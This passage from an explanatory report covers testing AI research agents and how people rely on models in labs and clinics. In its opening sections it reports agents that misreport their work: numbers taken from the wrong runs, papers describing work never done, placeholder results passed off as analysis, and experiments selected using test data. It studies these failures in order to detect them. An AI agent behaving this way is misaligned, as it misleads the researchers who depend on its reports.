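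The ranking was more consistent between the two judges. Opus 5.5 failed papers by OpenAI's agents on 1.3% of the integrity criteria, papers by Anthropic's agents on 8.1%, and papers by open models on 23.9%, the same order as Astra's. Since a judge from a competing company also failed OpenAI's papers least often, Astra's lead probably did not come only from marking its own work. Opus 5.5 was most lenient, relative to Astra, with Anthropic's agents, but 30 papers are too few to show whether this was favouritism.

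All 15 projects ran entirely on computers, which made it possible to record everything the agents did. In a wet lab, a log can record that a robot dispensed 5 millilitres from a bottle, but not whether the bottle held the right reagent.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that when a number in an agent's paper is unsupported, the agent has usually taken it from the wrong place in its own files rather than invented it. They checked by hand where 211 reported results, from 18 submissions, had come from, and traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind.

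In one paper, the agent reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but that figure came from the older method it was trying to beat. Another paper reported an error of 0.045, which was actually the standard deviation from a different run. Some agents reported the result of a single run as the average of several.

The obvious automatic check searches the agent's files for each number in its paper and treats any missing number as invented. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because an agent's files contain so many values that almost any short decimal appears in them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the last digits of reported numbers, about 88% of the altered numbers also appeared in the files, although none was the actual result being reported.

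This finding also weakens the case that agents mostly misplace numbers and seldom invent them. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, around 88% of them could still have matched something in its files by chance. The observed share was 47 of 53, or 89%. The individual cases are better evidence. An agent that reports the old method's accuracy as the new method's has probably mixed up two results. But one paper gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, and the only match in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. Mix-ups also can't explain the 68 papers that described work the agent had never done. In all these cases, the reader needs to know which run produced the number.

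Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to answer this. For each number in a paper, it finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It then compares the set of words around the number, *C*, with the set of words in the entry's label and file path, *E*:

score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, general labels that overlap with everything. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained the value 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, above the program's threshold of 0.12. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if none of them scores as high.

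The program certified only 85 numbers, about 23% of all results, and 78 of them were traceable to the right source. More than half of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable too, so anyone who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On numbers not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were correct. A laboratory could therefore accept the numbers that pass both checks and have a person look at the rest.

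Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. The program contains no language model, so its results can't be biased towards agents built on a related model. Astra's figure comes from only four papers, with about 28 numbers each, while the other agents' papers averaged more than 100. Fewer numbers are easier to keep track of, but this doesn't fully explain the differences between agents, because Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged about 104 numbers per paper and the program certified only 8% of Opus 4.8's.

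Claude Opus 5.5's result shows a limit of the integrity check. The model met about 93% of the integrity criteria in the papers the program checked, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The rubric has two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so the judge examined only a few headline results. Opus 5.5 usually got those right, but the rest of its numbers may be much harder to trace.

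### Reproducing published studies

New research has no known answers to grade against, so testers can ask agents to repeat published research instead. *ReplicationBench* (2025) does this for astrophysics, on the assumption that an agent that can faithfully reproduce existing work is likely to be reliable in new work too.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 20 papers in computational biology. The agent receives a paper's raw data, its research objective and detailed guidance on methods, and has to reproduce the paper's results, such as a table of genes whose activity changed. In one task, on worms that lack a certain gene, the agent has to analyse two kinds of RNA data separately and then combine them to find genes whose regulation changed in both. A filter keeps agents from downloading the original paper or its processed data.

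A program compares each of the 138 requested results with the published version. For a table of measurements, it separately scores how well the rows, columns and values match, then multiplies the three scores. A result passes at 0.80 or above, so a table with three equal scores needs about 0.93 on each.

When BixBench3 came out in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, with 48%. Edison Scientific, which built the benchmark, has since added newer models to its leaderboard (*BixBench3*, 2026). Three have passed 50%, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 52.3%. Agents do much better on shorter investigations of biological data. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81% and took about 18 minutes per task, while the average attempt in BixBench3 took nearly seven hours.

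The pass mark may make the agents look worse than they are. Koch and colleagues had experts rate 25 of the agents' results, and those that kept the original biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. They used this average as the pass mark, so some results that the experts found acceptable probably scored below it. Claude Opus 5 also lost points on three tasks for putting results in the wrong format. And the published results may contain errors that an agent would have to repeat to get credit.

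Agents did worse on large datasets, averaging 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 36% on the others. Their pass rate didn't fall steadily with the number of analysis steps. It was 30% for results that came directly from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away and 24% for those further on. Errors may still build up over a long analysis.

In some of the worst attempts, the agent inserted placeholder results in place of a real analysis. BixBench3 detects these by comparing them with the published table. New research has no published table to compare with, so a placeholder could be mistaken for a finding.

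An agent that runs an analysis well may not report it honestly. Kimi K3 scored 47% on BixBench3, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its papers for Into the Unknown passed on integrity, compared with six of Sol's. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different fields. Still, a laboratory that picks an agent by its score on reproducing known results should test separately whether the agent reports its own work accurately.

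### Auditing the record behind a result

Suppose the chemistry laboratory asks an agent to analyse five years of incident records. The agent's report contains 40 results, one of which is that a new rule on waste bottles cut spills by 30%. The laboratory wants to check the report before extending the rule to other sites.

Before the agent starts, the laboratory should write its own list of the analyses it wants, so that it can compare the finished work with that list. An agent's own checklist may leave out the same things as its work, as Claude Fable 5's did. The laboratory should also have the agent save every result under a descriptive label and insert numbers into the report directly from those files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that this would prevent most of the mix-ups they found.

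The auditor should first trace each number to the log of the run that produced it and check that the run used the right data and measure. The 30% may appear in the agent's files but refer to a different building, or to all incidents instead of spills. If the auditor can't find a number's source, the laboratory shouldn't use the number until someone has recomputed it.

The auditor should also look for runs the report leaves out. If the rule had no effect and the agent tried 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in both systems they studied, which used results on the test data to choose which experiments to report.

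Next, someone has to compare the method in the report with the code. If the reported method excludes duplicate records, the code should contain a step that removes them. Automatic auditors are still weak at finding faults in code. In one test in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor caught 30% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 programs were defective, it would catch 6 of them and raise about 13 false alarms. A person who knows the subject should therefore read at least the code behind the main results.

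The last step is to rerun part of the work from the raw data, which can reveal reported results that the code doesn't produce. Suppose rerunning would show that 4 of the 40 results are wrong, and the auditor picks which results to rerun at random.

| Results rerun | Chance of finding at least one of the 4 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 95% |

A small sample will usually reveal widespread problems but can easily miss a few isolated errors. The auditor should therefore always rerun the results that the decision depends on, here the 30% figure, and choose others to rerun at random. Rerunning the agent's code repeats any mistake in it, so a chemist should also recalculate the change in spills from the original incident records without using that code.

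## Testing people who work with a model

In the laboratory's more cautious arrangement, the safety officer still reads every plan, along with the model's comments. The number of hazards that get through depends on what the officer does with those comments. The officer might dismiss a correct warning as another false alarm, or skim the rest of the plan after seeing a wrong "safe". A chemist who asks the model directly might leave out an important fact, such as the size of the vessel, or ask the wrong question. Testers can't measure how often these things happen by testing the model alone, so they have to include people in the test.

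### The model alone and people using it

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

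| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group.

Some participants left out details the model needed, and others didn't report the right condition when the model named it. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the model about severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but in about a third of all its conversations the participant didn't report the condition it had named. Improving the model's medical knowledge would have done little to fix either problem.

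The participants were acting out a scenario, whereas someone with real gallstones would know where it hurts. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But the trial shows that a model can score 95% without measurably helping the people who use it.

Replacing the people with simulated ones would save testers a lot of money. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a test of six models with simulated patients. When a model had to draw the facts out of the patient in conversation, its accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points compared with receiving the whole case at once. Accuracy fell sharply only when the simulated patient gave a biased account. Bean and colleagues found a gap of about 60 points with real people, and reported that simulated patients didn't predict it. The tasks differ, but a simulated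 patient who recites the relevant facts is probably much easier to help than a person who doesn't know which facts are relevant.

### Table salt and sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT. He had decided to remove chloride from his diet, and for three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

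The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know what he asked or what answer he got. They think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answers included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. According to the case report, the swap the man had read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

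The model may therefore have given a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, which the man then applied to his food. Or he may have mentioned his diet and received dangerous advice. These failures would need different remedies, and a test of chemical knowledge would detect at most the second. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded to a request for comment by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

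### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Medical researchers usually call over-reliance "automation bias". Telling people to trust the model less may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a test has to measure both. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation.

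A trial can distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance if the testers know which of the model's answers are wrong. They randomly assign people to work without the model, with right answers from it, or with wrong answers from it, and keep the cases otherwise the same. If people do worse with wrong answers than with none, they are over-relying. If they still make mistakes when given right answers, they are under-relying. Random assignment matters because people who choose to consult a model may differ from those who don't, or may consult it mainly on hard cases.

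Suppose people get a share *u* of cases right without the model, *r* when the model is right and *w* when it is wrong. If the model is right on a share *q* of cases, their accuracy with it is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*

This is higher than *u* only if

*q* > (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

Suppose the laboratory's model catches 96 of 100 hazardous plans, and officers working alone catch 90. When the model flags a hazard, officers catch it 97% of the time, because they dismiss a few correct warnings. When the model wrongly clears a plan, they catch the hazard only 55% of the time, because they read the plan less carefully. At these rates, the model has to catch more than 83% of hazards for officers to do better with it than alone.

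| | Hazards caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 90 |
| Model alone | 96 |
| Officers with the model | 95.3 |
| Officers who accept every correct warning and read as carefully as before | 99.6 |

With the model, the officers do better than they did alone but slightly worse than the model alone. They fall 4.3 hazards short of the best possible result, 99.6, missing 2.9 through under-reliance and 1.4 through over-reliance. The 99.6 is probably too high, because it is calculated as if officers find the hazards the model misses as easily as any others, and some hazards are hard for both.

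### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best trials that deliberately insert errors into a model's suggestions come from medicine, and their results may not carry over to scientists. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with serious errors inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

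This trial compares wrong advice with right advice but has no group without advice, so part of the gap between the groups could come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice harming. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study that included a no-advice baseline. In simulated diagnoses by 223 health professionals, right advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

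An older experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
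|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were ratings without explanations. A language model can add a fluent explanation, which might make people trust it more, though the review found no direct test of this.

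Inexperienced readers would average about 62% if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if only 5% were wrong and the readers behaved in the same way. A trial with many planted errors therefore exaggerates the loss in ordinary work. But readers who rarely see an error may stop looking for them, and each error would then do more damage than it did in the trial.

Physicians may also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30 points). The physicians with access may have relied on the model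 too little, but they may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

Results vary with the task and the user. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions significantly helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. An employer that tested only trainees would therefore overestimate the benefit to its specialists.

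Scientists can often run a control or repeat a measurement, which a physician with a written case can't do. This should make over-reliance less damaging when a check is quick, but scientists may behave more like the doctors when it takes months. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its answers are harder to verify, and that showing them an explanation doesn't consistently help.

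### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether models help inexperienced people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Participants worked alone, with equipment and safety training but no protocols.

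Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. These were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for all five tasks.

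| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with models and five without completed the core set. The models therefore gave no significant advantage on the main outcome.

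People with models showed smaller signs of benefit too. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than people without models. Their higher success rate (69% against 55%) narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference became significant (P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session. This result is weak evidence by itself, because even if models made no difference to any of the four later tasks and the results were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one task gave a P value this low.

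The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can put a group ahead at many steps. A statistical analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, but its result fits the pattern in the table.

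So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. The planners had assumed that 19% would complete the core set without models and 40% with them. The results were compatible with a true ratio of completion rates, with models to without, anywhere from 0.24, a large handicap, to 2.62, a large advantage. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from about 7% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one. It also can't show how much today's much stronger models would help, or how much models could help people with more practice using them.

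The records partly explain why the models didn't help more. For the DNA task, models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the other group, but their requests were right about as often. A trained biologist might have noticed the errors. Because nobody planted the errors or tracked how each person responded to them, the trial can't distinguish over-reliance from inexperience.

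Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a flask. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Asking people who have never used a model for a task therefore seems a poor way to find out whether it would help them.

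### The same generation of models on written tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of about the same age on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. A gain that large on the core laboratory tasks would fall outside the range Hong and colleagues consider plausible.

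The main difference is probably what people had to produce. A novice can hand in the model's answer unchanged on a written test, but in the laboratory someone has to carry it out. A company that tested its staff only on written questions could therefore greatly overestimate what they can do in the laboratory.

Even on written tasks, people using models often scored lower than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to do better, which suggests that participants relied on the models too little. Deferring helps on a test where the model is usually better than the person and a wrong answer loses only a mark, but that doesn't make it a good rule for high-stakes use.

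On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This could mean that people contribute something beyond the model's own ability on such questions, but a few participants had found exam questions posted in full online, so the result needs repeating. The written tests also included only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues randomly assigned only the other 47 participants, who did the programming tasks.

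Participants were badly overconfident with or without a model's help. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% with models and 35% without. A manager shouldn't treat "I checked it and I'm sure" from someone new to a field as evidence that a model's answer is right.

### How scientists check what they get

Neither of these biology studies tested experienced scientists using a model, and neither planted errors. Most of the evidence about working scientists comes from surveys and usage records, which show how often people say they check a model's answers, or seem to check them, but not how many errors they catch.

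Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), a report that Google released in September. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes.

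These hours could have been spent carefully checking a few important answers or glancing at hundreds. They also depend on the field. Codreanu points out that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein function in living systems. The respondents estimated their own savings, and they came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

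In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme, analysing about 580,000 messages from five weeks in August and September. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. A follow-up often doesn't mean that the scientist examined the answer, so this finding is only partly reassuring.

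EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that a request counted as followed up if the next scientific message in the same conversation came within seven days and asked for clarification, checking or revision. A chemist who asks ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph has followed up without checking anything. One who asks "Are you sure?" has only asked the model to check its own answer, which may not reveal an error it makes every time. A chemist who compares the answer with a handbook, or runs the reaction, has checked it properly, but the conversation doesn't show it.

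The true share of checked answers could therefore be much higher or much lower than a third. The two-thirds of answers without a follow-up could include some that scientists verified elsewhere, accepted without reading closely, or gave up on. To find out, researchers would have to observe scientists at work or, better, give them some answers known to be wrong and count how many they act on.

*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about the study, reports that about 45% of the 251 scientists surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the tool's value. The article also reports outside criticism of the study. A program sorted the messages into categories without anyone reading them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the sorting by hand. The participants had also signed up because they were interested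 in AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported productivity gains because people judge their own productivity badly, AI enthusiasts especially so.

Both companies sell the models they studied. Several of the Google study's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and all three of the OpenAI study's authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it. They disclose these ties, and their data would be hard for anyone else to get. But both companies benefit if readers conclude that scientists save a lot of time and check the results carefully, so the self-reported savings in particular need to be measured independently.

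### A trial for the safety officers

The laboratory could measure its officers' reliance on the model directly. Together with other sites, it might recruit 20 officers and ask each to read 90 old plans over several weeks, 15 of them hazardous. Each hazardous plan would have three versions: one without comments, one with a correct warning from the model, and one with comments that wrongly call it safe. Each officer would read five hazardous plans in each version, assigned at random. This gives 100 readings per version, enough to measure a catch rate of 55% to within about 10 points if the readings were independent. The real margin would be wider, because one careless officer affects several readings.

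The test should use mostly safe plans and keep the model's false alarms. At the rates found earlier, only a fifth of the model's flags would be correct in an ordinary year, and officers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. If half of the test plans were hazardous, most flags would be correct and officers would have little reason to dismiss them. A test with 15 hazards in 90 plans still has a higher rate than the 5% of ordinary work, but at 5% each officer would have to review 300 plans to see 15 hazards.

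Where possible, the wrong comments should be errors the model has made, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. The officers should know, as they would at work, that the model makes mistakes, but not which comments are wrong. Starting with a run of correct comments, as Dratsch and colleagues did with the radiologists, would let the officers settle into their usual level of trust. Nobody would carry out the plans, and the laboratory would reveal the errors afterwards.

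The same trial could test a remedy by having half of the officers write down their own judgement before seeing the model's comments, while the other half see the comments first. Suppose that judging first raises the catch rate on wrongly cleared plans from 55% to 80% and changes nothing else. The officers would then catch about 96.3 of every 100 hazards instead of 95.3. With 50 hazardous plans a year, they would catch one more hazard every two years.

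Officers may also become less careful after months of mostly correct comments, which a trial lasting a few weeks would miss. The laboratory could therefore occasionally add an old hazardous plan with a wrong comment to the plans officers normally review, and stop it before anyone carries it out. If officers catch fewer of these plans in the second year than in the first, the laboratory will know that they have become less careful, even if there has been no accident.

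## Deciding how far to rely on a model

The laboratory now knows roughly how often its model is wrong and how often its officers catch the errors. To set a rule for using the model, it also needs to know how much harm an error would do and how much work it takes to check for one.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that a check catches, *H* the harm from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking an answer prevents *p* × *s* × *H* of harm on average, so it pays if

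*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a model calculates reagent quantities and gets 2% of them wrong. A chemist who recalculates them catches 90% of the errors, at a cost of $50 in working time per quantity. Checking 1,000 quantities costs $50,000 and catches 18 errors, or about $2,800 per error caught. The check pays for itself if a wrong quantity costs more than that on average. A spoiled test reaction usually costs less, but a ruined production batch costs far more.

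The table shows how much an error has to cost before a $50 check pays.

| Wrong answers | Check catches 90% | Check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $560 | $1,000 |
| 2% | $2,800 | $5,000 |
| 0.5% | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | $56,000 | $100,000 |

The error rate should come from answers like the one in question. Model B, from the section on confidence, was wrong on 1% of the plans it was sure about and on half of the others. A $50 check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $5,600 in the first group or $110 in the second. If the laboratory used the model's overall error rate of 21%, it would get a single threshold of about $270 for both groups and check either every plan or none.

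Checkers also reject some correct answers. If the chemist rejects 5% of the correct quantities and redoing each one costs $200, these rejections add about $10 to the average cost of a check and raise the break-even point from $2,800 to about $3,300.

A check can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. After the chemist's check, 0.2% of the quantities are still wrong. If the benefit of using the model for one answer is *B*, the model is worth using with the check only if

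*B* > *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H*

Many laboratories won't put a price on an injury. They can instead set a limit on missed hazards per year and choose the cheapest arrangement that meets it.

### Proposals that a laboratory tests anyway

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed with OpenAI's models bound to five targets. About 11% of the designs based on GPT-6.2's work bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). These designs are valuable because a laboratory makes and measures each one before anyone depends on it, whereas a hazard screen that was wrong 89% of the time would be worse than useless. If making and measuring each design costs $200, a laboratory pays about $1,800 for each binder it finds.

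If designs succeeded independently, 20 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one binder, but designs for the same target tend to fail together. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models used open-source design programs to design proteins against 16 targets. Outside laboratories made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound, but none of the designs for one target, a protein called MBP, did. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, the chance that 30 designs would all fail would be less than 1 in 10,000. A company that needs a binder for one particular target therefore can't rely on the average success rate.

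Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic, which benefits from a high hit rate, but the outside measurements and the release of all the designs make the count hard to inflate. The models' rankings were also useful, since 49% of the designs they ranked first bound to their targets. A laboratory with little money for testing could start with those. The 27% and OpenAI's 11% come from different targets and methods, so they don't show which company's models are better.

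The measurement has to be good too. Suppose 11% of designs bind, and the measurement detects 95% of them but also gives a false positive for 2% of the other designs. About 15% of the apparent binders would then be false. A second measurement would remove most of these, unless something about the design causes a false positive every time. A protein that binds well may still lack other properties a drug needs, or even be toxic, so the company can rely on the measurement to choose what to study next, but not to decide what to give a patient.

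OpenAI's cloning experiments with GPT-5 show why a second measurement matters. Cloning here means inserting a gene into a ring of DNA that bacteria will copy. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on a standard procedure in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them, counted the bacterial colonies and gave the best results back to the model. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria.

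The scientists measured each variation only once at first. When they retested the top eight from the five rounds, many showed smaller gains than before, as expected after picking the best of many noisy measurements. If 44 variations were all exactly as good as the standard procedure, and each measurement had a typical error of 30%, the best one would still appear about 1.7 times as good.

One variation from the fifth round did hold up, with a 2.6-fold gain, and the best method of getting DNA into the bacteria gave a 36-fold gain. Together they produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA, and three repeats confirmed this. OpenAI cautions that the gains are specific to its set-up, so another laboratory should run its own comparison before switching.

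Some errors show up as soon as someone tries to carry out a model's proposal. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, and the cost of the protein fell by about 40% compared with an earlier published benchmark. At one point GPT-5 included so many reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. Ginkgo noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. This improvised fix was harmless in a small tube of proteins but could be dangerous in a reaction that gives off a lot of heat.

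### A hazard screen has no later test

If the model wrongly clears a hazardous procedure, a chemist then carries it out. The laboratory therefore needs a model with a much lower error rate than a protein designer does.

Suppose the laboratory improves its instructions to the model and halves the false alarms, to 10% of safe plans. In a new test, the model again misses 4 of 100 hazardous plans. In a year with 50 hazardous plans and 950 safe ones, it would flag 48 hazardous plans and 95 safe ones. An officer who reads only the flagged plans would read 143 instead of 1,000 and never see about 2 hazardous ones, or up to 5 if the true miss rate is at the upper limit of the test's estimate.

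The laboratory could instead use the model as a second reader. The officer reads every plan and writes down a judgement before seeing the model's comments. The table compares the arrangements, using the officers' catch rates from the previous section. Officers catch 90% of hazards alone and 97% when the model flags the hazard. When the model wrongly clears the plan, they catch 55%, or 80% if they judge first.

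| | Plans the officer reads | Hazardous plans that go ahead, if the model misses 4% | If it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Officer reads only flagged plans | 143 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Officer reads every plan, comments first | 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Officer reads every plan, judges first | 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If the model really misses 4% of hazards, having the officer read only the flagged plans is safer than having the officer read every plan without the model, and takes a seventh of the reading. It is no longer safer if the model misses more than about 7%, and a test with 4 misses in 100 hazardous cases can't rule that out. The laboratory would need a larger test, with about 12 misses in 300 hazardous cases, to bring the upper limit on the miss rate just under 7%. Using the model as a second reader is better than relying on the officer alone until the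 model misses about 41% of hazards, so it is the more sensible choice while the test is small.

Reading the 857 cleared plans for extra safety, at $50 each, costs about $43,000 a year and catches 1.6 hazards (80% of 2), or about $27,000 per hazard caught. The cost per hazard is about $11,000 at the upper limit of the test and about $107,000 at the lower limit.

Whether the reading is worth paying for depends on how often a hazardous plan leads to an accident, since a chemist may notice the problem at the bench or a fume hood may contain the gas. If one in 20 of the hazardous plans that go ahead injures someone, and the laboratory counts an injury as a loss of $1 million, the average loss is $50,000 per plan, and the reading is worth its cost at the central estimate. If only one in 100 injures someone, the average loss is $10,000, and the reading is not worth its cost.

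The laboratory could also read only some of the cleared plans. Suppose 200 of them involve strong oxidisers, high pressure or very toxic substances, and these contain 1.5 of the 2 missed hazards on average. Reading them would cost about $8,300 per hazard caught, compared with about $82,000 for the other 657. A test with only 4 misses can't show which kinds of plan contain the missed hazards, so the laboratory would have to choose the group mainly by how much harm a mistake could do.

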